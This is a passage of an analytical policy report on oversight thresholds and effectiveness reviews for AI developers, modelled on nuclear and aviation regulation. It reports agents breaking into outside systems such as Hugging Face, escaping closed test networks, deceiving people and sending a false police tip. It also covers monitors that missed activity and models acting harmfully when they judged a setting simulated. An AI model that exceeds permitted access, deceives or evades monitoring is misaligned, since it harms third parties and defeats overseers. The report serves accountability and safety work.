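4. The NRC sends the decision to the operator and publishes it with the memorandum.
5. Staff examine why the exception was necessary and whether the rules should change.

A deviation changes the response but never the plant's column, so the public can see which response the plant's record would normally have led to and who chose a different one.

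### Cross-cutting themes and issues

Under the Action Matrix, the NRC responds mainly to serious findings. To detect patterns among minor ones, it counts findings in each of the three areas that its cause codes cover. Enough findings in one area make a "cross-cutting theme", and a theme that persists becomes a "cross-cutting issue".

| Area | Condition for a theme | Condition for an issue |
|---|---|---|
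| Human performance | At least 20 findings in 12 months | The same theme in three consecutive assessments |
| Problem identification and resolution | At least 12 findings in 12 months | The same theme in three consecutive assessments |
| Freedom to raise concerns | Within 18 months, a finding that affects more than one person, an NRC letter about a "chilling effect" on staff, or certain enforcement actions over discrimination | The same theme in four consecutive assessments, unless the operator has made enough progress |

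The NRC makes these assessments twice a year, for the 12 months to June and the 12 months to December. A human-performance theme that first appears in the year to December 2027 could therefore become an issue no earlier than the assessment for the year to December 2028. By then the plant would have had at least 40 human-performance findings in two years.

The consequences increase slowly. The first time a theme appears, the NRC records it in a letter to the operator. If the theme appears again, staff consider whether the operator's remedies are working and may inspect them. Once the NRC has opened an issue, it must follow up. If the issue is still open in the next letter, the NRC may ask for a public meeting or an assessment of the plant's safety culture. If these fail, senior officials may meet the operator's board of directors. None of these steps moves the plant to a different column of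 the NRC's Action Matrix.

These rules would be slow to detect a communication problem. Inspectors may still use the detailed cause codes to choose an area, but since May the agency has counted findings only by area. A plant with 19 findings in a year, all due to poor teamwork, would not reach a theme if it had no other findings in human performance. Under the previous rules, six findings with the same code were enough.

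NRC staff have less formal ways to act sooner. They can warn an operator of a possible weakness in safety culture if findings in similar areas increase for more than one quarter. Before each annual assessment, they also check two years of findings for an unusually high number in areas such as engineering or procedures, and finding one can lead to a focused inspection. Both methods depend on someone noticing the pattern and deciding it matters.

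### Why NRC staff wanted a simpler programme

The NRC has changed the number of findings needed for a theme several times. A 2006 draft required more than three with a common theme, and commenters complained that "common theme" was unclear. In 2015 the NRC raised the threshold from four findings with the same code to six, added a separate threshold for each broad area, and required three consecutive assessments before opening an issue.

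The NRC staff's 2025 paper gave several reasons for replacing the codes with three areas. An event often has several causes, so choosing a single code could be subjective. Inspectors and operators also put more effort into choosing the code as a plant approached a threshold. Under a 2024 law and a May 2025 presidential order, the agency also had to make its oversight more efficient and less burdensome.

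The staff also had ten years of results. Since 2015, plants had reached the threshold for an area 12 times and the threshold for a single code 6 times, but the NRC had opened only two issues. The original threshold of four findings would have produced 89 themes, half of them lasting only one assessment. The staff concluded that operators were correcting these problems without intervention. Some inspectors concluded instead that the thresholds were too high for the programme to be effective.

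How often plants reach a threshold depends on where the NRC sets it, and doesn't show whether the plants that reach it have worse problems. This is a weakness in the staff's argument for counting by area. They suggested that an area was a stronger indicator of problems in a plant's culture because plants reached that threshold twice as often. The staff acknowledged that a specific code also helps an operator work out where to look for a cause, which a label as broad as "human performance" does not.

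An earlier NRC review provided better evidence for keeping some version of the programme. It found that plants with a theme, meaning a pattern among minor findings, were at least twice as likely as others to leave column 1, the lowest level of oversight, within the next year. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have been a precursor to a serious accident. Such patterns therefore seem to give useful warning, at least at nuclear plants, though nobody has shown the same for AI developers.

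The commissioners approved the change in January 2026, although the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five disapproved of part of the staff's package. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commission also told staff to re-evaluate the thresholds for a theme or propose another objective method, so the limits of 20 and 12 may change again.

### Aviation's alert levels

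An airline or aviation authority can derive its alert thresholds from its own past results. The *Safety Management Manual* of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes a method based on the standard deviation, which measures how widely past results scatter around their average. The airline or authority sets alert levels at one, two or three standard deviations above the average, and often assigns the higher levels to more senior managers.

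ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example with annual rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the alert levels for the next year are 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The lowest level equals the rate in two of the four past years, so an ordinary year could reach it. That is acceptable if the first response is only to look more closely. According to the ICAO manual, reaching an alert level does not necessarily indicate failure.

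A company with an erratic record gets more lenient limits under this method. Suppose two AI developers each had six communication-related incidents last year.

| Incidents in each quarter last year | Average | Standard deviation | First alert | Second alert | Third alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0, 4, 0, 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

If each developer now has a quarter with 3 incidents, the steady one reaches its third alert, while the erratic one does not reach its first. The steady developer's limits are also too strict, because chance alone would produce 3 or more incidents in about a fifth of quarters at this average. Four quarters are far too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

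ICAO says that alert levels work best with plentiful data from purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines, and are arguably less relevant where people interact with technology. Its international standard does not require an alert level for every indicator. At an AI developer, alert levels would suit an automatic measurement, such as the share of agent runs that a monitor blocks, better than a count of failed hand-offs between teams.

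### One developer under three rules

Consider a fictional developer with 1, 3, 3 and 4 communication-related incidents in four successive quarters, and about the same amount of activity in each. One of the incidents in the second quarter is severe. The regulator has three escalation rules:

- Severity: respond to any severe incident.
- Persistence: respond after two successive quarters with more than 2 incidents.
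- Accumulation: respond when the total over four quarters reaches 8.

| Quarter | Incidents | Running total | Severity rule | Persistence rule | Accumulation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | 3, one severe | 4 | **Yes** | No | No |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | No | **Yes** | No |
| 4 | 4 | 11 | No | Yes | **Yes** |

The severity rule brings a response in the second quarter, as soon as the regulator learns of the severe incident. But an investigator who looks only at that incident might treat it as isolated. The persistence rule brings a response at the end of the third quarter, when the problem has clearly continued. The accumulation rule is the slowest. If the regulator updates the total whenever an incident arrives, the total reaches 8 with the first incident of the fourth quarter. If the regulator waits for quarterly figures, three more incidents happen before it responds.

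If the severe incident had been minor, the regulator would have had no reason to respond until the end of the third quarter, after seven incidents. Lower limits would bring an earlier response but more false alarms. The limits used here suit a developer that normally has about one such incident a quarter. A developer that normally has two a quarter would reach eight in a year more often than not, even with no change in its practice.

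### What stronger oversight could involve

The regulator also has to decide how to respond. It could do anything from requesting information from the AI developer to halting a model's release. The regulator's legal powers may limit the choice more than the evidence does.

| Response | Suitable occasion | Existing legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | A first signal, before anyone knows the cause | EU AI Act, Article 91; investigation by a state attorney general; congressional subpoena |
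| Focused audit | The same weakness persists | EU AI Act, Article 92, for evaluation of a model; Illinois audits from 2028, on a yearly schedule |
| Independent investigation | A severe incident, or doubts about the developer's own explanation | EU AI Act, Article 92, in part |
| Limits on internal use | Failures continue during the developer's own testing | Unclear; possibly a court order |
| Halt to release | The same weakness could cause serious harm after release | EU AI Act, Article 93 |

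The EU has the broadest powers. Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. The Act does not tie any of these steps to a number of incidents, so the Commission would have to judge when a pattern was serious enough to act on.

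An evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act examines a model, so it might not establish why one team failed to tell another about a test. An independent investigation of the developer itself may therefore still require the developer's consent, as METR's investigations have.

In the United States, the first step is the easiest, and California's Attorney General has already taken it with OpenAI. An annual audit in Illinois could examine a repeated weakness, but if the pattern appeared just after one audit, almost a year might pass before the next.

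Limits on internal use would be the most relevant response to a case like the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model, but they have the least certain legal basis. Article 93 concerns models that a provider makes available on the market, and SB 53 relies on reports and civil penalties. A California court can order a company to end a public nuisance or an unfair business practice, so the state's lawsuit against OpenAI could in principle lead to restrictions on its testing, but only after a long dispute about one company.

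The NRC can order a shutdown because nobody may run a nuclear plant without its licence, but AI developers in the United States do not need a federal licence to train or release a model. A regulator without licensing power could still use a letter like the one the NRC issues in column 4, which records an operator's commitments in terms that inspectors can check. For example, a developer might agree to stop running a certain kind of test until an outside engineer had confirmed that the network was closed. Publishing the agreement would make it harder for the developer to abandon it quietly.

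### Fixed rules under pressure

A developer that knows the thresholds for stronger oversight in advance can see when it is approaching one and correct the problem first. Fixed thresholds also help officials, who can always find a reason to delay if they have complete discretion. It is easier to tell a powerful company that it has reached a limit that applies to everyone than to tell it that its record has become worrying.

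But companies and politicians can also press for changes to the rules themselves. The presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC then removed the rule under which white inputs accumulated. The change may have been justified, since the staff had evidence that plants rarely used up their allowance of white inputs. However, it applied to every plant, so it had a wider effect than any individual exception would have had.

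Fixed rules also fail when an event is one their writers didn't foresee. A severity list from 2025 might not have mentioned an AI model that sends a false tip to the police. An experienced reviewer could see why such an event mattered without waiting for a new rule. The NRC's deviations are a good compromise because officials can choose a stronger or weaker response than the one prescribed, but must give written reasons that outsiders can read.

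### Gaming the thresholds

Any limit gives people a reason to stay just below it. ICAO warns that a target for the number of safety reports can discourage reporting if it is a maximum and produce trivial reports if it is a minimum. The extra effort that went into choosing NRC codes near a threshold shows that the choice of code had become important enough to argue about, though it doesn't prove gaming.

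At a nuclear plant, NRC staff decide how significant each finding is. But an AI developer usually writes its own incident record, and a small change to an entry can affect whether a rule applies. The table shows how different choices would have changed the outcome for the fictional developer.

| Choice in the record | Incidents by quarter | Severity rule | Persistence rule | Accumulation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
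| Original record | 1, 3, 3, 4 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
| Rate the severe incident as minor | 1, 3, 3, 4 | Never | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
| Split the severe incident into three minor ones | 1, 5, 3, 4 | Never | Quarter 3 | Quarter 3 |
| Merge two incidents in the third quarter | 1, 3, 2, 4 | Quarter 2 | Not that year | Quarter 4 |
| Date one third-quarter incident to the fourth | 1, 3, 2, 5 | Quarter 2 | Not that year | Quarter 4 |

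Splitting the severe incident avoids the severity rule, but the developer then reaches the accumulation limit a quarter sooner. Merging incidents or moving a date avoids the persistence rule but doesn't affect the other two. No single choice in the table avoids all three rules, so there is good reason to use them together. A developer that both downgraded the severe incident and moved one date would still avoid all three until the fourth quarter.

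The regulator can make it harder for a developer to stay below a limit by misreporting incidents if it has an auditor rate the severity of a sample without knowing how close the developer is to the limit. The auditor should also check every incident that the developer has split, merged or redated. Many such changes are honest corrections, so the regulator should look for changes that repeatedly keep the total just below a limit.

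### Old incidents and new searches

A developer that searches its old logs may find several past incidents at once. If the regulator counts them from the date of discovery, the developer could reach an escalation threshold because it looked carefully. If the regulator counts only from the date of occurrence, incidents that stayed hidden long enough might never count.

The NRC makes a limited exception for old design problems at nuclear plants. It does not add such a problem to a plant's other inputs if the operator found it through a voluntary effort, was unlikely to have found it through normal checks, corrects it within a reasonable time, and has no current weakness of the same kind. Inspectors still review the problem.

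Anthropic's four hacking-test incidents would probably not meet these conditions, even if the NRC's exception covered more than design problems. The company found them through voluntary searches, but it acknowledges that it could have checked more thoroughly at the time, and the same weakness recurred over several months. An old incident from a test system the company had since replaced would be more likely to qualify. Applied to AI developers, the exception would encourage careful searches without excusing weaknesses that still exist.

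### Thresholds that models outgrow

A limit on the number of incidents that was reasonable for last year's systems can quickly become too strict or too loose. A regulator could allow for a developer's growth by limiting the rate of incidents instead, but the number of people harmed may still rise while the rate stays the same. It is therefore better to limit the rate, to detect worsening practice, and to separately limit the total number of severe incidents.

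New models can also make an old severity scale misleading. Unauthorised access to one outside system may do little damage if the agent stops there, but much more if a later model can use that access to reach many others. The regulator could rate incidents by both the actual damage and what might plausibly have happened next, though reviewers will disagree more often about what might have happened.

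Nuclear plants change slowly enough for the NRC to keep a threshold for a decade. The regulator should review thresholds more often for AI developers, perhaps once a year and after any major change in how the company uses agents. When it changes a threshold, it could apply both the old and new versions for the next four quarters, so that a developer cannot leave closer supervision merely because the threshold has moved.

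## Whether past corrective action shows in current performance

A regulator that has tightened its oversight of a developer also needs a rule for relaxing it. The developer will usually say that it has fixed the problem, and it may be right. Finding out requires an effectiveness review, a later check of whether a corrective action worked rather than whether the developer carried it out. AI developers announced many corrective actions in 2026 but published much less evidence of the results.

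### Four separate claims

When a company says it has fixed a problem, it may mean that it promised a corrective action, completed the action, aimed it at the cause, or found that it worked. The table applies these four claims to a hypothetical developer whose testing team kept failing to tell its infrastructure team when a test needed a closed network. The company's remedy is a new request form.

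| Claim | Evidence for it | Why the problem might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Promised: the company will introduce a form | A dated plan with a named owner | Nobody does the work |
| Completed: staff use the form | Filled-in forms for recent tests | The form doesn't ask about the network |
| Aimed at the cause: the form asks whether the network must be closed | Timelines of the earlier incidents | The infrastructure team doesn't read it |
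| Effective: networks are closed when they should be | Checks of the networks themselves | The checks cover too few tests |

Some promises are too broad to test. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI wrote of the need to keep its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards ahead of the risks from more capable systems. An auditor could not say when the company had done this.

Another of OpenAI's commitments is much easier to check. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. An auditor could take every alert from one quarter and compare the times with these limits. Even full compliance would not show that the tools catch all worrying activity, because the limits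 apply only after detection.

### The NRC's criteria for resolving a problem

The NRC has detailed criteria for judging whether a nuclear plant operator really corrects its problems. In the team inspection held every three years, NRC inspectors look for an operator that:

- schedules and completes corrective actions in a time that suits their importance to safety;
- evaluates the consequences if it defers or cancels an action, and considers temporary protection;
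- makes sure that the completed action deals with the problem it originally observed;
- tracks the actions intended to stop a significant problem from recurring until they are complete;
- reviews whether those actions worked, and develops new ones if they did not.

The NRC expects formal effectiveness reviews only for actions meant to stop a significant problem from recurring. For lesser problems, the operator has to confirm that the repair fixed the original fault. An AI developer with hundreds of minor entries in its record could sensibly make the same distinction, provided it treats a group of minor incidents with a common cause as significant.

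The NRC also lists signs that an operator is falling short, such as taking no action after an effectiveness review finds a problem, or repeatedly failing to notice that completed repairs did not correct the fault. When inspectors discover a problem themselves, they consider whether the operator had already tried and failed to fix it. If important actions are unfinished when an extra inspection ends, inspectors follow up on them later, so an operator cannot close the matter with a plan alone.

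### Recovered indicators

A nuclear plant's performance indicators can return to normal before anyone has shown that the plant is safer. Under the rules for its Action Matrix, which sets the level of oversight for each plant, the NRC keeps the added oversight in place until the operator passes a supplemental inspection, which examines the causes of the problem and the operator's response. If a poor indicator recovers before then, the NRC replaces it with a "parallel" finding of the colour the indicator had before it recovered. For example, if an indicator turns white in the second quarter and green in the third, and the plant passes its inspection in the fourth, the plant returns to normal oversight in the fourth quarter.

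One of the NRC's examples shows why the rule is necessary. A plant has three radiation-protection events in the first quarter, which turn an indicator white. By the third quarter two of them are too old to count, so the indicator turns green even if nothing at the plant has changed. An AI developer that reached a limit on incidents over four quarters would likewise fall back below it just by waiting.

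A plant can also pass the inspection while its indicator is still poor. A few more events may be unsurprising if inspectors approved a plan that the operator had not yet carried out. But if the corrective actions were already in place, further events suggest that the actions did not work, and inspectors can investigate and consider a violation. The reviewer therefore needs to know when each action took effect, which may be weeks after the company announced it.

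The NRC demands more of plants in column 4, the worst in which a plant may still operate. It keeps a plant there until it has inspected the commitments recorded in its letter to the operator, even if every original finding is closed. It looks for sustained improvement and checks that new events do not reveal similar weaknesses. It notes that real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters. The NRC may also continue some of the extra oversight, including up to 200 hours of inspection, for up to two years after it closes the original findings.

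Bank examiners in the United States have traditionally followed a similar principle. After a bank made the required changes, they could keep a concern open until the changes had worked long enough to seem lasting. The federal banking agencies began revising how they treat such concerns in 2025, so current practice may be less demanding.

### What a quiet period can prove

Developers will point to a period without incidents as evidence that a corrective action worked. The strength of that evidence depends on how many incidents the developer would have had without the corrective action. If the average was 2 incidents a month, the Poisson model described earlier gives a 13.5 per cent chance (e^(−2)) of a month with none, and a 1.8 per cent chance (e^(−4)) of two such months in a row. One month without incidents is therefore weak evidence of improvement, but two in a row are fairly strong evidence.

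These figures hold only if the reviewer chose the months in advance, normally by starting on the date the corrective action took effect. Over a year, a developer whose incident rate never changes has about an 83 per cent chance of at least one clean month and a 17 per cent chance of at least two in a row, so a company that announces success after its first clean month will often be reporting a chance result.

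A quiet period also means little if the developer was doing less of the risky work. If the company in this example cut its runs by three quarters, it would expect half an incident a month, and the chance of a month with no incidents would rise to 61 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their riskier work in the summer of 2026. A lack of incidents in that work during the pause would not show whether the new safeguards worked.

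A useful rule is to wait until the developer has done enough work that it would have had about three incidents at its old rate. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance of having none in that time is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. The wait is six weeks at 2 incidents a month, and 600 days at one serious incident every 200 days.

### Zero failures in many runs

The same reasoning applies to tests. If each run has a probability p of failure, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

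95 per cent upper bound ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006. A reviewer would need about 70,000 comparable runs without unauthorised access to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 700,000 to be as confident that it had fallen to a tenth of the old rate.

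The runs must also be comparable and independent. A thousand short runs do not fairly test for a failure that happened in runs of 10 hours or more. If all the runs use one test environment, a clean result shows that staff closed that environment properly, but not that they will close the next one. To judge the staff, the reviewer has to count separate set-ups. Thirty clean set-ups put an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the rate at which staff fail to close an environment.

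Checking the set-ups directly can give an answer much sooner than waiting for incidents. Suppose an audit of old tests finds that one set-up in ten had an unintended internet connection, although very few led to harm. If none of the next 30 set-ups has one, the chance of that result without any improvement is only about 4 per cent. Near misses are valuable in an effectiveness review because they happen often enough to reveal a change.

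### Regression to the mean

Companies tend to take corrective action after an unusually bad month, and the following month is usually better whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose a regulator demands corrective action whenever a developer has 6 or more incidents in a month. If the true average stays at 2 a month, the months that trigger the demand average about 6.4 incidents and the months that follow average 2, a drop of more than two-thirds even if every corrective action is useless.

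As when testing for a rise, the reviewer should leave out the bad month and compare the period after the corrective action with the ordinary months before it. Showing an improvement this way usually takes a long time. Suppose a developer had 24 incidents in the 12 months before the bad month and 6 in the six months after its corrective action. Its rate has halved, but if the underlying rate had not changed and activity was equal in each month, a result at least this good would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. After a full year at the lower rate, with 12 incidents against 24, that probability falls to about 3 per cent.

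A comparison group can help show whether a corrective action reduced incidents. If a developer introduces a new check in half of its teams first, and incidents fall equally in both halves, the check probably isn't the reason.

### When an old failure counts against present practice

A developer may discover an incident long after it happened. The NRC's exception for old design problems, which keeps them from adding to a plant's level of oversight, is a useful model for deciding whether such a discovery reflects current performance. The NRC still publishes the true significance of a fault that meets all four of the exception's conditions. The exception is meant to encourage operators to search for hidden faults before they need the equipment in an emergency.

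The table applies the conditions to the January 2026 incident, in which an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model attacked outside systems during a hacking test. This is an analogy, because the NRC did not write its rule for AI evaluations.

| NRC condition | January incident | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator found the fault through a voluntary initiative | Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR | Yes |
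| The operator corrects it within a reasonable time, takes long-term action and looks for similar failures | Anthropic announced new safeguards on 31 August and widened its search | Probably |
| Recent routine checks were unlikely to have found it | A check of the network or a fuller review of transcripts could have found it | Doubtful |
| It does not reflect a current weakness | The same weakness led to three more incidents between April and July | Not in August |

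A developer with very weak routine checks can meet the third condition more easily, because it can truthfully say that those checks were unlikely to find anything. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A fairer test for AI developers is whether a reasonably careful company's checks would have found the incident. In January the model tried to end its task eight times over a long run, which a routine review might well have noticed.

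Whether the fourth condition is met can change over time. The weakness persisted until at least July, so any account of Anthropic's practice in 2026 should include the January incident. If the new safeguards work, a reviewer in 2027 could reasonably treat the weakness as past. Anthropic disclosed the incident after announcing those safeguards, but the incident happened seven months before the announcement, so it is not evidence that they failed.

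### Anthropic's August safeguards

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk parts of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed both kinds of test and most of the training. Some training environments still needed a staff review or an updated monitor.

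Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single protection, configuring the test environment correctly. The new measures add several more. The table shows how far each measure had progressed by early September and what evidence Anthropic had published that it worked.

| Corrective action | Weakness it addresses | Progress | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify before each hacking test that the environment is closed | Nobody confirmed that there was no internet connection | Required of partners and adopted internally | None published |
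| Tell the model which targets and actions are permitted | The instructions set no such limits | Same | Reruns of one incident |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Models looked elsewhere when a target failed | Same | None published |
| Block escape attempts as they happen and alert a person | Nothing stopped a run once it went wrong | In use for internal hacking tests, with a version for higher-risk training | Caught the behaviour in past incidents |
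| Extend after-the-fact monitoring | Anthropic had reviewed only some of the activity | Covered most internal use of agents | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

Anthropic's wording on what partners must do became firmer within days. In August, it had only "asked" them to commit to the practices, but in September it described requirements they must meet. An auditor should ask for each partner's signed commitment, then the verification record of each test.

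The reruns provide the best evidence that one of these actions targets a real cause. Anthropic replayed moments from the incident in which its Opus 4.7 model attacked a real company. With no changes, the model acted against the company in about 69 per cent of samples. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but adding a firm note that access was prohibited reduced the figure to zero. The percentages are consistent with 48 samples per condition, in which case the true rate with the note could still be as high as about 6 per cent. This is good evidence for stating limits clearly, though it comes from one model in one situation.

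Anthropic had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of agents, then found that the monitoring would have missed the most worrying of the incidents the company studied. The corrective action had been completed but was not effective enough. The company says it is improving the monitor and has added another in the meantime. That is the right response to a failed effectiveness review, but the improved monitor will also need to be reviewed.

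The August measures may also have been too narrow. They focused on hacking tests and higher-risk training, while the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications came from other work on live websites. These events suggest that Anthropic had not yet looked widely enough for similar weaknesses, which is part of the NRC's second condition. They do not show that the measures failed, because the tip and at least some of the applications came before them.

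Anthropic's check of its recent internal evaluations could provide a useful baseline. The company found various faulty configurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. If it published how many configurations it had examined and how many were faulty, a reviewer could repeat the count in six months.

### The replay tests

Anthropic also tested whether its newer models would behave better in a similar situation, using a simulated hacking exercise that was impossible to solve within its stated limits. According to its September report, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 31 per cent for Opus 5. These actions included deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system.

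The table gives the results for all eight models. The intervals assume 150 independent runs for each.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 15–28% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 21–35% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 16–29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 32–47% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 75–87% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 8–18% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 24–39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 26–41% |

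The rate fell by about 49 percentage points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, with an interval of roughly 39 to 59, so chance cannot explain the drop. But Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the eight models, so comparing Mythos 5.1 with it makes the newer model look better. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 show no clear improvement on this test over the Opus and Sonnet models that came before Mythos 5. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four separate runs, had a lower rate than either of them. The older models may have done less harm partly because they were less capable, but these figures are not enough to tell.

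Other tests give stronger evidence of progress. In one, a model could finish simulated coding work only by crossing a boundary. The share of runs in which it tried to do so fell from 59 per cent for Mythos 5 to zero for Mythos 5.1, and from 48 per cent for Opus 4.7 to 15 per cent for Opus 5. In another test, none of the production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic does not state how many runs that second test had, but the error bar on a related result suggests about 50, which would put the upper bound on each model's attack rate at about 6 per cent.

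The newer models did not improve in every case. Anthropic also gave each model the record of a real incident up to just before a harmful step, and let it choose the next step. Mythos 5.1 avoided the harmful step in about 75 to 85 per cent of samples for each of the three incidents tested. Opus 5 avoided it every time in the Mythos 5 incident, in about half the samples from the Opus 4.7 incident, and almost never in the incident involving an internal research model. Even Mythos 5 avoided it more often in that last incident, in about 38 per cent of samples. A developer that reported only the Mythos 5 incident could have claimed complete success for Opus 5.

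It is also doubtful that corrective action caused the improvement. Anthropic says it had not closely tracked biased reasoning until it analysed these incidents, and it attributes the lower levels in newer models to independent changes in training. The results are therefore evidence of how the models behave now, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's response to the incidents worked.

Anthropic is cautious about what the simulated exercise can predict. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often the same conditions arise in ordinary use. The newer models did harm only when they said, correctly, that the setting was simulated. This might mean that they would behave well in a real setting, or that they would do harm whenever they mistook a real setting for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

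A replay cannot show whether somebody will close the network before the next test or how later models will behave. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified two unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between August and October. The published results for the hacking exercise include only production models. Anthropic has sensibly made the scenario a standard part of its testing before release, but future models could improve on this scenario without improving on others. An auditor should keep some scenarios that the developer has not seen.

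### OpenAI from May to October 2026

OpenAI's record is harder to interpret because incidents and corrective actions followed one another quickly. The table puts them in order of occurrence.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity; its agents reportedly take over a German website | Incident |
| 18 June | An agent gains access to non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Incident |
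| July | Agents in a test break into Hugging Face | Incident |
| After the breach | OpenAI restricts internet access from its test environments | Corrective action |
| By 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, strengthens its research environments and expands monitoring | Pause and corrective action |
| By 26 August | Smaller training runs have resumed; the largest planned run is still on hold | Partial resumption |
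| September | A research model uses a configuration error to gain limited internet access | Incident |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Pause |
| Before 1 October | OpenAI uses teams of agents to test its defences and repairs the weaknesses they find | Corrective action |
| 1 October | Training resumes | Resumption |
| 22 October | METR and Redwood Research report weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year | Outside review |

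OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning for models it intended to release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company said it would use smaller runs to check its safeguards before starting the largest one. This was a sensible way to gather evidence, because a failure in a small run should do less damage.

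The table leaves out two unauthorised actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and OpenAI notes that the agents were not explicitly told how they could use it. The actions are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI could keep its own test environments closed.

### How to interpret the September incident

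The September incident came weeks after the August corrective action. The action may have failed, but the incident might also have been a different kind of failure, or one that OpenAI would not have noticed in the spring.

In July, the agents used a previously unknown software flaw, while the September model used a configuration error, so OpenAI could have fully repaired the July flaw and still had the September incident. But OpenAI had described its August work as strengthening its research environments in general, and a research model then reached the internet from one of them.

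OpenAI's own tests after the September incident are the best evidence that the August work was incomplete. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that its agents had found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. These weaknesses let the agents leave closed environments and reach the live internet. The findings show that the earlier hardening had left several routes open, but they do not by themselves show negligence, because determined testers nearly always find something.

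According to The Tribune, OpenAI also said its tests found no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. This assurance is limited because it does not rule out a difficult route that agents could hide, or an easy one that the monitors would catch.

Better detection may explain part of the difference between July and September. About 700 agents took part in the July attack over two days, whereas OpenAI described the September access as limited and contained. If one model had briefly gained similar access in May, OpenAI might never have known. But even if better detection is why OpenAI found the September incident, it cannot explain why the incident happened.

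The most reasonable reading is that OpenAI's prevention was still inadequate in September while its detection and response had probably improved. An auditor could test this with three pieces of evidence:

- **The history of the configuration error.** If the error was already there in August, the hardening work missed it. If someone introduced it later, OpenAI failed to control changes to an environment it had just secured.
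- **The times of the first alert and of the shutdown.** These would show whether OpenAI met its own 30-minute standards.
- **A search of logs from the spring with the current monitors.** If it found many similar cases of limited access, the September incident would look less like a new deterioration and more like a long-standing problem that OpenAI could now see.

OpenAI's broader review of past activity might provide the last of these. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Without the date of each incident, this count of organisations cannot show whether such activity became rarer after August.

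The same caution applies to the October resumption. OpenAI restarted training 11 days after the pause began and announced the restart 22 days later, on 23 October. Even if nothing went wrong in those 22 days, that would be very weak evidence of improvement. The July and September incidents were about 70 days apart. If that were the true average gap, there would be roughly a 73 per cent chance of 22 quiet days without any improvement. One gap is a very poor estimate of an average, but a longer average gap would make the quiet period even less informative.

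### Who has checked the corrective actions

Developers have brought in outsiders more often to examine what went wrong than to check that the remedy worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate its main findings and identify changes to technology, policies and procedures.

The pilot review that METR and Redwood reported in October came closer to testing safeguards than their account of the breach had. It found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since completed repairs to all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The reviewers said they had not verified the repairs, and no other outsider has confirmed that they are effective. The weaknesses also make a quiet period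 before the repairs less reassuring, because OpenAI's monitors could have missed some activity.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such a review can find weak reasoning, but it cannot establish whether staff carried out what the report describes. METR's November study of Anthropic does not establish this either, because it examined how AI speeds up the company's research. That study is separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents.

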